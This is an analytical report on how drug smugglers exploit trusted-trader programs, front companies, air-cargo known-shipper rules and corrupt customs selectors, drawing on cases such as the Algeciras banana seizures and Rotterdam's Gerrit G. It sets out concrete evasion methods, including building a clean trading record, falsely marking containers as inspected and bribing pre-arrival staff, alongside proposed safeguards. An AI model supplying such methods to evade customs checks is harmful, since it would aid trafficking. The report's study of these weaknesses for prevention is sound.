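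Vetting the carrier more thoroughly might help, but vetting the importer would not, because the importer isn't the one lying. Several of the agency's warning signs concern carriers, such as one that stops answering messages or hands the load to another company without approval. The agency suggests that importers consider working only with firms certified by CTPAT or Partners in Protection, Canada's trusted-trader program. That should reduce the number of dishonest people who see the documents, although a certified carrier can also have a corrupt employee.

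### What holders can still do

Companies and travelers can catch some of this misuse themselves, because they know what their own shipments and cars should contain. The Canadian agency advises importers to match shipments against purchase orders as soon as possible, which may expose a delivery they never ordered. It also recommends checking seals on arrival and using carriers that track loads in real time. Most of these steps reveal the fraud only after the contraband has crossed the border. Importers could stop it earlier if customs alerted them each time someone used their business number, as banks do for card payments.

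Shipping companies can let fewer employees see collection data. Janse told OCCRP that some were trying this, along with staff training. Restricting access also protects employees, since traffickers have less reason to threaten someone who can't look up the container they want.

Travelers are advised to check the trunk and the underside of the car before crossing, vary their routes and remove old SENTRI stickers. CBP also warned drivers to inspect their vehicles after every trip, Times of San Diego reported. These habits are difficult to keep up for years against a danger that most people will never meet. One SENTRI member who crosses weekly told inewsource that his family had warned him to check his car but that he didn't usually worry about it. Changing routes is also hard for a teacher whose school starts at the same time every day.

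US authorities advise drivers who find drugs to report them immediately, and in San Diego they had not charged any of the unwitting drivers who found drugs under their cars. The doctor and his colleague in Juárez also reported what they found, but they went to jail for it. In September 2025, a driver in Tijuana found three large bags in his trunk, left them on the street and then called the police, according to SanDiegoRed's *Driver Discovers Drugs Hidden in Car, Prevents “Blind Mule” Smuggling Attempt* (2025).

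## Front companies and the known-shipper rule in air cargo

Smugglers who use a front company as the importer avoid the risk that an honest importer will notice a delivery it never ordered and call customs. They also control the paperwork and the unloading, so they don't need to copy car keys or steal release codes. But they have to wait while the company builds a reputation, and someone's name has to go on its documents.

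### How a front company earns trust

A front company that relies on trust starts by importing ordinary goods, describing them accurately, paying its duties and passing any inspections. Once its shipments look routine, its owners add contraband to some of them and keep the rest legitimate.

Spanish investigators found that one network could send 40 containers a month to Europe, only some of which held drugs, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Largest cocaine seizure in Spain in the port of Algeciras*. Suppose a front company imports 40 containers a month, one of them with drugs, and officers open 5 percent of its containers at random. They would open two a month and take 20 months on average to open one with drugs, after opening about 39 clean ones. Each drug load has a 5 percent chance of inspection, however many clean loads the company ships. But if customs treats the clean results as a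 reason to cut the rate to 1 percent, the average wait rises to 100 months.

In the Spanish case, officers began monitoring the network's shipments and in August 2023 found almost 9.5 tonnes of cocaine in banana boxes. *Aprehendido en el Puerto de Algeciras el mayor alijo de cocaína intervenido*, a press release from the Spanish tax agency (Agencia Tributaria), mentions more than 30 different logos on the drugs. If these were the marks of different trafficking groups, many customers may have shared the cost of one trading operation, which would make a slow and expensive front more affordable.

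Smugglers can found a company, buy one or take over its management. A new company is cheap to set up but has no record. An established company comes with one, so customs would have to notice the change of owner rather than anything odd about the trade. Taking over the management, perhaps through debts, threats or hidden investment, is even harder to detect because the registered owners may stay the same.

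Published cases mostly involve companies that smugglers seem to have set up themselves. A Spanish investigation announced in February 2024 may be an exception. Agencia Tributaria (2024) reported signs of hidden financing in various businesses, including companies that grew bananas in Ecuador and exported them to Europe. If drug money financed working banana exporters, traffickers may have gained influence over firms with genuine records. But the financing may only have been a way to launder money, since the other businesses included sports centers in Marbella and shopping centers in Granada.

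### Thirteen tonnes of cocaine in a banana container

The clearest example of a trading record making inspection harder is a 2024 seizure at Algeciras. On October 14, Spanish officers opened a container from Guayaquil and found 13,062 kilos of cocaine hidden behind bananas. Agencia Tributaria's *A shipment of 13 tons of cocaine was intercepted in Algeciras* (2024) calls it the largest seizure from a single container in Europe. The importer, based near Alicante, had been receiving large quantities of Ecuadorian fruit for years, and the agency said this had made its shipments extremely difficult to analyze and inspect.

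The importer's good record didn't protect the shipment, because customs and police databases showed that the exporter had a history of trafficking. Ecuadorian police helped Spanish investigators profile the shipment, and a scan showed that the contents did not match the declaration. Checking the records of both the exporter and the importer takes little effort, and it works even when one of them has an excellent reputation.

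Williamson's *Spain's record drug seizure uncovered a corrupt network* identifies the importer as Abadix Fruits and reports that authorities believe it was a front. After an earlier seizure in 2021, the smugglers switched exporters but kept using the same importer. Officers who find drugs in a regular importer's container have good reason to suspect that outsiders put them there, so a front company can survive a seizure by posing as a victim. Posing as a victim would have been much harder in 2024, because the cocaine was in bricks cut to fit boxes identical to the banana boxes. Smugglers could hardly have arranged that by breaking into a container at a port.

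Williamson also quotes emails in which people linked to the shipment complained that containers were sitting in the port for weeks. If that was true, the importer was not getting fast treatment, whatever its record. But they wrote the emails after officers had flagged the container, when they were trying to distance themselves from it.

The tax agency described an established trade history but did not mention AEO status. When it announced the seizure, police had arrested one partner in the importing company and were looking for its two managers. The claim that the company was a front was still unproven.

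### Fronts in American freight cases

American prosecutors have proved that smugglers used front companies, but the fronts in those cases seem to have had little reputation to exploit. Carlos Salazar-Garcia of Atlanta ran sham produce companies. In December 2022, agents in Laredo found 119 pounds of cocaine among electronic transformers that one of these companies was having shipped to a farmers market in Georgia. Eleven months later, agents in McAllen found about 66 pounds in limes bound for another of the companies. DEA's *Operator of Sham Produce Companies Sentenced to Federal Prison for Cocaine Importation* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and received ten years in September 2026.

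The announcement doesn't mention any certification or explain why agents inspected the loads. But a produce company that arranges a delivery of transformers should attract attention. By using a second company for the limes, Salazar-Garcia may also have given up any track record the first had built.

DEA's *Final Defendant Sentenced In Scheme To Use Fresno Trucking Front To Smuggle* (2014) describes an older case in which a group used a trucking company to hide cocaine in legitimate cargo going to Canada. The last defendant, Armitdeep Mann, received five years and one month for a conspiracy that ran from July to September 2012. That is too short a time to earn much trust, but a trucking front can also benefit from the reputation of the companies whose goods it carries. Again, the DEA does not mention certified status.

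A 2025 indictment alleges the misuse of an official status. In *United States of America v. Ralph Olarte* (2025), a federal grand jury in the Central District of California charged two men and their Los Angeles freight companies with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of goods into Mexico since at least 2013. One of the companies, Sport LA, was a bonded carrier, so CBP had authorized it to move goods through the United States before anyone had paid duty on them. Two sister companies allegedly shipped under Sport LA's bond and identification number. The grand jury also listed 13 Mexican companies that allegedly posed as the customers to hide the real ones.

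Bonded status is a different permission from trusted-trader status. A bonded carrier provides a financial guarantee that it will meet its customs obligations, and the charges don't suggest that the bond made inspections less likely. At the Mexican border, the defendants allegedly relied on bribes instead. FreightWaves' *California freight forwarder charged with smuggling billions in goods* reports that they used WhatsApp to direct drivers into lanes staffed by corrupt officials. One defendant, Humberto Lopez Belmonte, pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said he and the company had done nothing wrong.

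### The known-shipper rule

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) allows only known shippers to send cargo on passenger planes. Freight forwarders, which combine packages from many senders and deliver them to airlines, do most of the vouching for shippers. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) put the cargo loaded onto passenger planes at 12 million pounds a day.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Known shipper program* (2006), a forwarder must "determine the shipper's validity and integrity" and keep known shippers' cargo separate from other cargo. Without that separation, an unknown shipper's cargo could travel under a known shipper's name. When TSA requires it, the forwarder must also submit information about its shippers and update it after learning of a change.

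The Code of Federal Regulations puts the same duties on US airlines and also requires them to ensure that cargo is screened or inspected. Its counterpart rule for foreign airlines covers cargo that they load in the United States. None of the three rules defines "validity" or "integrity", so the test is left to each company's own security program. Validity presumably means that the business exists, which is fairly easy to check. Integrity is much harder to check, especially when a front company has so far behaved honestly.

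A forwarder loses money if it turns a shipper away, unlike the government specialists who check CTPAT members, and the shipper can then try a competitor. Every forwarder and airline can check TSA's central database to see whether a shipper is already known, so a dishonest shipper needs to convince only the least careful of about 3,500 companies.

The reasonable case for giving forwarders this job is that they regularly handle the customer's goods and invoices and may notice a change that an official who visits every few years would miss. In FreightWaves' *CBP grounds $1.8 million cocaine shipment at San Juan Airport*, Brandon Fried, director of the Airforwarders Association, said that a stranger who turns up with boxes should face credit checks and a review of whether the business is legitimate. But forwarders check credit mainly to avoid customers who don't pay, so the checks may not catch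 a front company that uses drug money to pay on time.

### What auditors found, and what has changed

Early checks on known shippers were poor. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) found that the known-shipper program might not provide adequate assurance that shippers were trustworthy, and that its requirements might not stop terrorists from qualifying. Companies could choose whether to use the central database, which held about 400,000 of an estimated 1.5 million known shippers, and the information in it might not have been reliable. TSA could not look for suspicious patterns among the other 1.1 million because their details were scattered across the files of individual forwarders and airlines.

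These weaknesses mattered because known-shipper status partly took the place of inspection. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Transportation Security Administration's Oversight of Passenger Aircraft Cargo Security Faces Significant Challenges* (2007) described the program as one of TSA's primary means of screening air cargo. TSA's inspectors rarely watched airlines accept or screen cargo and usually checked the paperwork instead. When the auditors visited 40 cargo facilities at five large airports, they found shipments that were documented as screened but had not been. The audit covered screening, not how forwarders vouch for shippers, but inspectors who rely on documents would also have trouble finding a forwarder that approves shippers without properly checking them.

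Staff training and vetting were also a problem. TSA inspectors found more than 2,640 violations of air cargo security rules between October 2007 and June 2008, according to Security Magazine's *TSA Has Failed to Improve Security, Says Report*. Of these, 1,655 concerned training and testing, and some employees were handling cargo without background checks.

Congress has since required the screening of all cargo on passenger planes, so known-shipper status no longer replaces a check for explosives. TSA's *Air Cargo Security Requirements* (2024) shows that forwarders and airlines must now enter their known shippers in the central database. They make about 800,000 electronic entries a year, and TSA pays an outside company $6.5 million a year to vet the businesses. That is about $8 an entry, which may cover checking that a company exists at its stated address but probably not much investigation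 of who controls it.

TSA estimates that an electronic entry takes two minutes, but this covers only typing in the details, not deciding whether to trust the shipper. About 1,400 shippers a year have details that cannot be entered in the system, so companies fill out a paper form recording a visit to the premises.

TSA collects much more about the people who run a forwarder than about those who run a known shipper. A forwarder's directors must provide their dates of birth, citizenship and five years of addresses for a security check. For a known shipper, TSA mainly lists the company's name, address and phone number. If smugglers bought a known shipper and kept all three the same, these details would not reveal the sale. The forwarder would have to report changes it learned about, but the new owners would have no reason to tell it.

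The effectiveness of universal screening depends on the companies that carry it out, many of them private. Biesecker reported in *DHS IG Says Vulnerabilities Exist In TSA Air Cargo Screening Program* that the inspector general had found weaknesses in how airlines and screening facilities looked for explosives. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) recommended field tests to make sure screening systems met TSA's detection standards.

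Cargo flying into the United States goes through another system, Air Cargo Advance Screening, in which CBP identifies high-risk shipments and refers them to the airline for further checks. CBP says that most shipments in the system come from known, high-volume shippers, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*. In a random sample of 309 referrals from fiscal 2017 and 2018, airlines had failed to fully resolve 138 before the cargo left for the United States. CBP had already identified these shipments as risky, so misplaced trust was not the problem. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP's ACAS Program Did Not Always Prevent Air Carriers from Transporting High-Risk* (2020) says that CBP and TSA accepted all four of its recommendations.

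### Few known-shipper cases

No published US prosecution appears to involve a smuggler who obtained or used a known-shipper account to move contraband. Seizures from air cargo are common. At San Juan Airport, for example, CBP officers with drug dogs found 161 pounds of cocaine in boxes of flowers, the third such seizure there in a year. But the boxes had arrived on a cargo plane from Bogotá, so the US rules for loading passenger planes did not apply to them.

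Known-shipper status is probably of little use to a drug smuggler. The Code of Federal Regulations requires airlines to screen cargo for explosives, other destructive items and stowaways, but not for drugs, although a screener might find some by accident. A smuggler can also avoid the rule by using a cargo plane. The status is more useful to someone who wants to put a bomb on a passenger flight, and the lack of smuggling cases is weak evidence of how well the program would stop that person.

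Forwarders can be corrupt too. Natalya Mazulina, a regional manager at the forwarder Delex Air Cargo, received 18 months in prison for conspiring to violate export controls, according to FreightWaves' *Freight forwarding manager sentenced for violating U.S. export controls*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Freight Forwarder Gets Prison Sentence for Export Control Violations* reports that the former owner of another forwarder received 24 months for conspiring to ship aircraft parts illegally to Russia. Both cases involved export controls, which shell buyers of AI chips also try to evade. Neither account mentions known-shipper status, but a forwarder that knowingly helps customers break export law is unlikely to vet them reliably under the known-shipper rule.

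### Certified importers in India and Mexico

Evidence that smugglers have abused AEO status in India or Mexico is also hard to find, though both countries have cases involving other kinds of official permission. The *Smuggling in India Report 2024-25* from DRI, India's customs intelligence agency, describes an importer that used a false declaration to obtain a duty-relief license and evaded an estimated 210 million rupees. TNN's *Rs 5.5 crore gold smuggling ring busted* (2019) reports the arrest of a trader accused of letting gold smugglers use his import code, which identified him as an importer but did not mean that customs trusted him.

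Part of the published debate over India's AEO program is whether officials refuse status too readily. Bar and Bench's *From Serious Customs Offences to Alleged Misstatements* criticizes officials for relying on principles from an older program, under which customs could revoke a firm's status after opening a case over a misstatement. Such strictness might keep out some front companies, but it would also punish honest firms for mistakes or unproved accusations.

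Mexico canceled the licenses of 41 customs brokers in 2025 over alleged illegal imports, according to Opportimes' *ANAM cancels 41 patents of customs agents* (2025). A broker's license lets its holder handle customs paperwork for others. The report doesn't give the AEO status of the brokers or their clients.

| Case | Official status reported | Charged or proved |
|---|---|---|
| Banana importer, Algeciras, 2024 | None, only years of trade | Alleged |
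| Sham produce companies, Atlanta | None | Proved by guilty plea |
| Trucking front, Fresno | None | Proved |
| Sport LA, Los Angeles | Bonded carrier | Charged |
| Delex Air Cargo manager | None for the shippers | Proved by guilty plea |
| Importer with false declaration, India | Duty-relief license | Finding by customs investigators |
| Trader in gold case, India | Import code | Arrested |
| 41 customs brokers, Mexico | Broker's license | Licenses canceled over allegations |

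### Why proven cases are so rare

None of these cases is a proven example of a front company gaining trusted-trader or known-shipper status and using it to smuggle. Vetting may deter some smugglers, as a Mexican customs official implied when he said smugglers had moved from fly-by-night firms to established truckers. But vetting has not been strict enough to fully explain the lack of proven cases, since CBP has certified some carriers that did not meet its minimum criteria. Those carriers had weak security rather than criminal owners, but a front company with good security might have been certified more easily.

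Bribing insiders is often cheaper and faster than setting up a front company. In 2000, the DEA broke up a Los Angeles marijuana ring that moved all its drugs through FedEx. According to the DEA's *Operation Green Air* (2000), the ring bribed FedEx employees, mostly drivers but also a security official. It could then use a large, trusted delivery network without founding a company or filling in an application. In a later case, prosecutors accused an airline employee of using staff privileges to ship drugs as cargo, according to the Justice Department's *Airport baggage handlers charged in wide-ranging conspiracy to transport drugs across country*. Smugglers who work through someone else's employees also keep their own names off the shipping documents, which in the Algeciras case led police to the importer's managers.

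Smugglers with a front company may also decide that certification isn't worth the trouble. The Algeciras importer's years of trade already made its shipments hard to inspect. AEO status might have reduced inspections further, but applying for it would have given officials reason to examine the company's books and its managers' records.

Some certified fronts have probably gone undetected. A successful one would look like an honest importer, even after a seizure, and CBP has so rarely carried out its standard investigation of certified firms that it has had few chances to tell the two apart. Press releases may also omit a company's certification because prosecutors don't need it to prove a drug charge. CBP could look for such cases by comparing the companies in past smuggling convictions with its old membership lists.

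The cost of corruption and the limited value of certification seem to explain more of the gap than good vetting does, but nobody knows how many fronts have gone undetected. Even a network with a well-established front may want help from an official. Williamson reports that in the Algeciras case, a police inspector in the economic crime unit allegedly searched police databases for investigations and passed what he found to the traffickers. Although the importer's record could make its containers look ordinary, the network couldn't use it to find out whether police were already watching them.

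## Customs officers who decide which cargo is checked

A corrupt official who can call off a container's inspection is far more useful to traffickers than one who can only find out whether police are watching it. Certification makes a firm's cargo less likely to be inspected, but an officer who selects cargo for inspection can take any container off the list, whoever shipped it.

At a land border, the officer in the booth has this power over one vehicle at a time. The former CBP officer who let in Sinaloa Cartel drugs could help only drivers who reached him. This is presumably why the defendants in the Los Angeles freight case allegedly sent their drivers to particular lanes. At a large seaport, an officer at a computer can pick out one container among millions, often before the ship has docked.

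### How Rotterdam chose containers

A December 2015 plan by the Dutch customs service (Douane), released with its *Resultaten inventarisatie kritische en risicovolle functies 2015* (2016), describes how the service selected cargo for inspection. About 7 million containers a year were then arriving at Dutch seaports, mostly Rotterdam. A computer compared each shipment's advance declaration with risk profiles and gave it points. Shipments that scored "red" went to inspection, and those that scored "white" went through. If a shipment scored "orange", an officer called a selector decided whether to inspect it and, depending on the points, had to give a reason.

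The profiles flagged about 1.2 million containers a year, and some 15 selectors chose about 55,000 of these for inspection. That is 80,000 flagged containers per selector, or more than 300 every working day. About 95 percent of flagged containers went uninspected, so a release by a corrupt selector would have looked routine.

Selectors had discretion only over orange shipments, so traffickers still had reason to use a container that looked fairly ordinary. An honest importer's name or a front company's trading record could keep the risk score below red, and a corrupt selector could then let the container through unchecked.

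### Gerrit G.

Gerrit G. was one of these selectors, in customs' pre-arrival department. Traffickers paid him 7.5 percent of the value of the drugs he let through, according to DutchNews.nl's *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam*. One of his methods was to mark a container as cleared and record that he had requested and checked its bill of lading, the document that describes the cargo. The Basel Institute on Governance's *How corruption helps drug traffickers adapt to strengthened border enforcement* (2025) adds that he gave traffickers information about the risk profiles.

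Police arrested a Rotterdam customs officer in April 2015, after intercepting 400 kilos of cocaine in a container from Brazil. At his home they found a bag with more than €1 million in cash and a note of the container's number, according to DutchNews.nl's *There are more corrupt customs officials at Rotterdam port*. He had another €1 million in bank accounts.

In 2017, a Rotterdam court sentenced G., a former customs officer, to 14 years in prison, two fewer than prosecutors had asked for. NL Times' *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port* reports that the court convicted him over two shipments totaling 3,400 kilos and cleared him of helping cannabis traffickers. Dennis van den Berg, who had paid him, received 10 years for importing cocaine, money laundering and possessing weapons. The middleman who first approached G. received four years.

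The authorities had seized both of those shipments, so even a corrupt selector could not guarantee safe passage. But G. admitted letting at least five shipments through, and prosecutors put his earnings at €3.5 million or more. His fee was about €2,000 a kilo, so that would cover about 1,750 kilos. If traffickers paid only for cocaine that arrived, those kilos were in addition to the 3,400.

The size of the fee suggests how risky traffickers thought the port was. A fee of 7.5 percent of a load's value makes sense only if it cuts the chance of losing the load by at least 7.5 percentage points. Customs inspected less than 1 percent of all containers and less than 5 percent of flagged ones. G.'s customers must have either expected a much higher risk of inspection for their own containers or paid him more than his help was worth.

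They also paid him far more than others paid for information. The hacker de Valk sold a package that cost about €130 a kilo for a load like the one in Limón, roughly a fifteenth of G.'s fee.

G. told police that other customs officials were involved in smuggling, including some senior to him and one who worked closely with him. He had an interest in spreading the blame, but in March 2016 prosecutors announced the arrest of a second Rotterdam officer. They suspected him of taking hundreds of thousands of euros over many years to keep containers from being searched. NL Times' *Customs officer accused of drug trafficking, money laundering* (2016) reports that, according to customs sources, both men worked in the pre-arrival department. The prosecutor would not confirm this.

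### A container checked before it arrived

After G.'s arrest, police investigators concluded that customs was not organized well enough to prevent this kind of corruption or discover it in time. Customs drew up a plan with 25 measures. In November 2016, the plan's final report said that the measures had been implemented and that no employee in the riskiest posts could still guarantee criminals an unchecked shipment. The report, released with Douane's *Gewenste onvoorspelbaarheid werktoedeling FT proces* (2017), also acknowledged that another serious incident had occurred during the work.

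Just over two years later, in February 2019, police arrested Hassan O., a 39-year-old Rotterdam customs officer, over 1,516 kilos of cocaine in a shipment of mangoes. Prosecutors said he had marked the container as already checked in the customs system while its ship was still at sea. In closing arguments reported in NL Times' *Customs agent linked to 1,500 kg cocaine bust could get 12 years*, they said messages on his encrypted phone showed that he did this often.

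They also tied his username to a container of bananas from Ecuador in December 2018. Someone had marked that container as checked before it arrived, too. An unknown company collected it, and 50 boxes disappeared, according to NL Times' *Arrested customs officer linked to second suspected drug transport* (2019). A sniffer dog reacted to the emptied container, but officers found no drugs.

O.'s lawyers argued that colleagues could have used his login, and that a camera on the office computers would have cleared him. After 18 months, investigators had found no unexplained money. The prosecutor suggested that the payment might not have arrived yet or that someone had funneled it elsewhere, which is possible but is not evidence of a payment. Prosecutors asked for 12 years in prison, and the court scheduled its verdict for August 7, 2020.

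The case is damaging for customs whether or not O. was guilty, because someone with access to a single account was apparently able to record an inspection that could not have happened. O.'s defense disputed only who had made the entries.

A likely reason is that many of the safeguards existed mainly on paper. Customs reviewed the 25 measures in 2019 and found only 7 fully in place and working, according to KPMG's *De beheersing van corruptierisico's door de Douane in de Rotterdamse haven* (2021), a study that customs commissioned. Staff told KPMG that new working groups kept starting over and that managers didn't always know what they were supposed to do.

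The corruption may also have shifted to a later step in the process. In January 2017, a customs memo had warned that criminals might respond to the new controls by looking for other steps to infiltrate. G. had interfered with the decision to inspect, whereas O. allegedly falsified the result of an inspection, which has the same effect. KPMG lists other methods from past cases, such as officers skipping part of a search or ordering so many inspections that nobody had time for the container with the drugs.

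Eleven Dutch customs officers faced prosecution for drug imports or corruption between 2015 and early 2021, eight of them from the Rotterdam area, and all eleven lost their jobs. About 1,060 customs employees worked in or for the port in late 2020, so the known cases there involve less than 1 percent of the staff. The true number is unknown. Customs had no separate category for corruption in its misconduct records, and it deleted even substantiated reports after three years.

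### Why better detection raises an officer's price

The break-even calculation for G.'s fee also works in reverse. If a load has a 10 percent chance of seizure, a trafficker might pay an officer who can remove that risk up to 10 percent of the load's value. If better scanners raise the chance to 40 percent, the most the trafficker would pay rises to 40 percent, while the officer's salary stays the same.

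The Basel Institute on Governance reached a similar conclusion from court cases, earlier research and five expert interviews. It found that stronger detection at Rotterdam had made traffickers more reliant on inside help, and that they shift their bribes to whoever has the access they need. With automation, for example, they have less use for a guard at a barrier and more for an official with access to the right database. In one case, a defendant said the going rate was €2 million for customs officers and €500,000 for everyone else, including the people who unloaded the drugs.

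In another case, investigators intercepted a conversation in which a member of a criminal network told a customs officer that he had arranged everything for an import except a way past the container scan. She had once worked in the pre-arrival department, and he urged her to return to it, find a contact there or apply for another job connected to scanning. He promised €1 million for each successful shipment. At her home, investigators found a printed list of officials in the scanning section.

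This explains how corruption can move, but there is less evidence that it has grown. A 2019 study cited by the institute could not robustly confirm that more effective enforcement bodies are more prone to corruption. One law enforcement official told the institute that corruption had changed rather than increased, and that the authorities were only now seeing its full extent. Since most known cases come from criminal investigations, more investigations will produce more cases even if officers are no more corrupt.

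Traffickers can also respond to better detection by going elsewhere. *Drug-related corruption at Schiphol Airport and the Port of Rotterdam* (Zürcher, Pardal and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study, mentions signs that tighter controls in Rotterdam were pushing traffickers to other ports. An officer could therefore charge more for each load but be asked to protect fewer.

Zürcher and colleagues asked experts to rate different kinds of corruption at the two sites. The experts gave bribery of enforcement staff the highest potential impact at both, 3.3 on a scale of 1 to 4. In Rotterdam, the next-highest threat was bribery in shipping and logistics companies, at 2.8. But the experts thought the port was fairly well protected against bribery of enforcement staff. They scored its defenses at 70 out of 100, compared with 52 for its defenses against blackmail of drivers and others who move goods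 inland.

The impact rating fits the court cases, but the score for defenses is less convincing. Customs had also been confident in 2016, and the panels had only 8 to 20 members, all involved in fighting corruption at the two sites, some of whom may have been rating their own work.

### Which safeguards would have worked

Requiring a second officer to approve each release would have made G.'s work much harder if he could not choose that officer. If two of the 15 selectors were corrupt and a computer picked the second reviewer at random, a release by one would go to the other only 1 time in 14. If the two could arrange to review each other's releases, the rule would not stop them. KPMG found that officers still swapped shifts despite rules against it, although at the time of the swap they often didn't know what work they would be doing.

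The larger problem is the workload. Selectors released more than a million flagged containers a year, and a colleague who has to approve hundreds a day will probably approve nearly all of them without looking. Customs could limit the second review to releases with high scores, or to cargo from the main cocaine routes.

Logs are useful only if someone compares them with other evidence. G. could keep his records in order by writing that he had checked a document, and the lie would have been discovered only if someone had asked for the document. The entries in O.'s case were much easier to catch, since the system could have rejected any inspection result for a container whose ship had not arrived. An automatic alert in December 2018 could have exposed the misuse two months before the mango shipment. But the log could not show who was at the keyboard, so a fingerprint check or a second login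 step would have helped both prosecutors and an innocent officer.

Rotation would have limited how long one selector could sell decisions about which cargo to check. Douane acknowledged in March 2016 that it had planned for years to rotate staff in risky jobs but had found this hard to do. Selectors need experience to spot suspicious cargo, and moving them also spreads sensitive knowledge around the organization. The officer whom traffickers urged to return to the pre-arrival department had already left it, but they still thought her contacts were worth paying for.

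Random inspections that no officer can cancel would remove the guarantee that traffickers pay for, but at a low inspection rate, a corrupt officer might not be caught for years. If customs had opened 2 percent of the containers that selectors released, and always found the drugs, it would have had only about a 10 percent chance of catching at least one of the five shipments G. admitted to. That would have meant about 23,000 inspections a year on top of the existing 55,000. Opening 20 percent of releases on the main cocaine routes would have raised the chance to 67 percent. Customs would have to keep its choice of containers secret until the search began, because corrupt officers have warned traffickers which containers were due for a full inspection, giving them time to remove the drugs.

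Rotterdam now checks all containers from Latin America, according to the Basel Institute on Governance. Traffickers on those routes therefore have little to gain from bribing the officers who select cargo for checks, but more reason to bribe the analysts who read the scans. Sending each image to a randomly chosen analyst, perhaps in another port, would make it harder for traffickers to know whom to bribe.

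Customs found that G. could look up shipments whenever he liked because he was allowed to work anywhere and at any hour. Right after his arrest, it ended working from home for several of the riskiest jobs.

Background checks were harder to change. New employees needed a certificate of good conduct, which generally covered criminal records from the previous four years. Customs estimated that repeating the check every five years for staff in vulnerable jobs would cost only about €12,000, but a January 2017 memo said that existing rules did not allow more screening. A check for convictions might not have stopped G. A financial check probably would have, since he had €1 million in the bank and flew business class to Curaçao several times a year. But a financial check might have cleared O., since investigators found nothing unusual in his finances after a year and a half.

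## How abuse was detected, and what authorities did next

Nobody in Dutch customs seems to have asked about Gerrit G.'s money until police had intercepted a cocaine shipment and searched his home. Most other known abuses of trusted status also came to light through a cargo search or a lead from a criminal investigation, and each method misses different kinds of abuse.

| Method | Example | What it can find | What it misses |
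|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of certified traffic | Marijuana in a SENTRI member's trunk, Calexico, 2010 | Loads that nobody suspected | Most loads, because officers check few vehicles |
| Dogs and scanners | Marijuana in a truck waiting in the FAST lane, Calexico, 2007 | Hidden drugs, whatever the driver's record | Vehicles that officers never screen, and well-concealed drugs |
| Officers' observation | Nervous driver with a load of tomatoes, Nogales | Drivers who know about the drugs and show it | Calm smugglers and unwitting drivers |
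| Mismatched data | Overweight container of plants, Limón, 2020 | Cargo that doesn't fit its paperwork | Small loads, and paperwork altered to match |
| Informants and intercepted messages | De Valk's messages on SkyECC | Organizers, insiders and past loads | People outside the group that police can reach |
| Reports by the firm itself | Mexican carriers phoning US customs about unscheduled stops | Tampering that only the firm can see | Firms that are complicit, frightened or careless |
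| Matching seizure records against membership lists | CBP's daily search for CTPAT members | Firms that turn up repeatedly | Anything officers didn't seize, and who was at fault |

Matching records depends on the other methods, since someone has to find the contraband first.

### Searches of certified drivers and travelers

On June 15, 2010, a 19-year-old Mexican woman drove a Ford Focus into the SENTRI lane at Calexico, California. Officers picked her car for a random check, and a dog alerted to the trunk. They found six bundles of marijuana there, in garbage bags and a garment bag, weighing more than 153 pounds. CBP revoked her membership and arrested her, according to Criminal Justice Online's *SENTRI Member Intercepted With Narcotics in Vehicle* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the agency's announcement. The port director said officers inspect members at random as a deterrent.

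The announcement doesn't say whether the driver knew about the drugs, and a random check can find drugs without showing who put them there. Large bundles in the trunk of a SENTRI member's Ford would also fit the method of the El Paso ring, whose earliest known load turned up the following month, but nothing connects the two cases.

Random checks are also the best way to estimate how much smuggling the other methods miss. If officers searched one SENTRI car in 200 at random and always found any drugs inside, each load they found would represent about 200 that entered the lane. CBP makes this kind of estimate for private vehicles. GAO reported in 2019 that CBP compares the major violations it intercepts with a projected total, but had set a target lower than the rate it was already achieving.

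To make such an estimate, CBP needs to choose the vehicles consistently and record what it finds. DHS OIG's *A Review of the Secure Electronic Network for Travelers Rapid Inspection Program* found problems with both in SENTRI, including how CBP decided how often to do random checks and how it documented the results.

GAO later found that trusted travelers commit fewer border violations than regular travelers, but that finding is hard to interpret without those records. Background checks probably keep many smugglers out, but officers also had more chance of noticing violations by regular travelers. At 11 of 14 SENTRI crossings in fiscal 2013, they spent at least about twice as long on the first inspection of a regular traveler as on that of a trusted traveler.

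On October 4, 2023, an officer at Pharr, Texas, sent a truck carrying marble sinks for a second inspection. Officers using a scanner and dogs found eight packages containing 19 pounds of cocaine, worth about $254,000. The driver was in the FAST program and his company belonged to CTPAT, according to Overdrive's *'Trusted' driver busted with $235,000 in cocaine at border* (2023). The Trucker's *Customs officials seize more than 253k at Texas border* describes the "supply chain entities" as CTPAT participants, so other firms involved in the shipment may also have been certified.

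Overdrive reports that the drugs were in the tractor, which suggests that someone with access to the cab put them there, rather than the people who packed the sinks. The port director credited "accountability testing" of trusted traders, but neither account explains why the officer chose this truck.

The search in Nogales, Arizona, began when an officer at the entry booth noticed that a truck driver seemed nervous. A gamma-ray scan followed, and officers found more than a ton of marijuana, worth $4.5 million, between pallets of tomatoes. CBP arrested the driver and revoked his FAST card, FreightWaves reported. Nervousness is weak evidence because honest drivers can be nervous too, but a scanner lets an officer check a suspicion without unloading the trailer.

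On April 7, 2026, officers at San Ysidro, California, sent a 25-year-old American SENTRI member for a second inspection. Images showed something unusual in the doors of his Honda Civic, and a dog alerted to the car. Officers found 20 packages containing 60 pounds of cocaine, worth more than $1.1 million, according to *CBP Says It Seized More Than 60 Pounds of Cocaine* (Myers, 2026). The man faces charges of importing and smuggling drugs. On April 13, CBP's regional director announced a seizure of more than 74 pounds from a trusted traveler at the same crossing. Hoodline (2026) dates that seizure to the same day. The different dates and weights suggest a second case, but the director didn't identify the driver or the car.

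CBP announced at least three other cocaine seizures from trusted travelers in the San Diego area in 2026. Hoodline's *Trusted Traveler Busted With 41 Pounds of Cocaine at Otay Mesa Crossing* (2026) covers one in March, and San Diego Red's *CBP detiene a usuaria de Sentri con más de 84 libras* (2026) covers one reported on December 5. Officers found the largest load, 131 pounds, in a pickup in July. For comparison, officers at all the region's crossings seized 455 pounds of drugs in the week of July 12 to 18 (Anguiano Monárrez, *Decomisan 131 libras de cocaína ocultas en camioneta de viajero SENTRI*, 2026).

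This run of cases could mean that more SENTRI members are smuggling, that officers are checking them more often, or that CBP is publicizing such cases more. The announcements also reveal little about which detection method worked. The one in March omits whether a dog or a scanner alerted officers first. Officers acting on a tip might call a stop "routine" to protect their informant.

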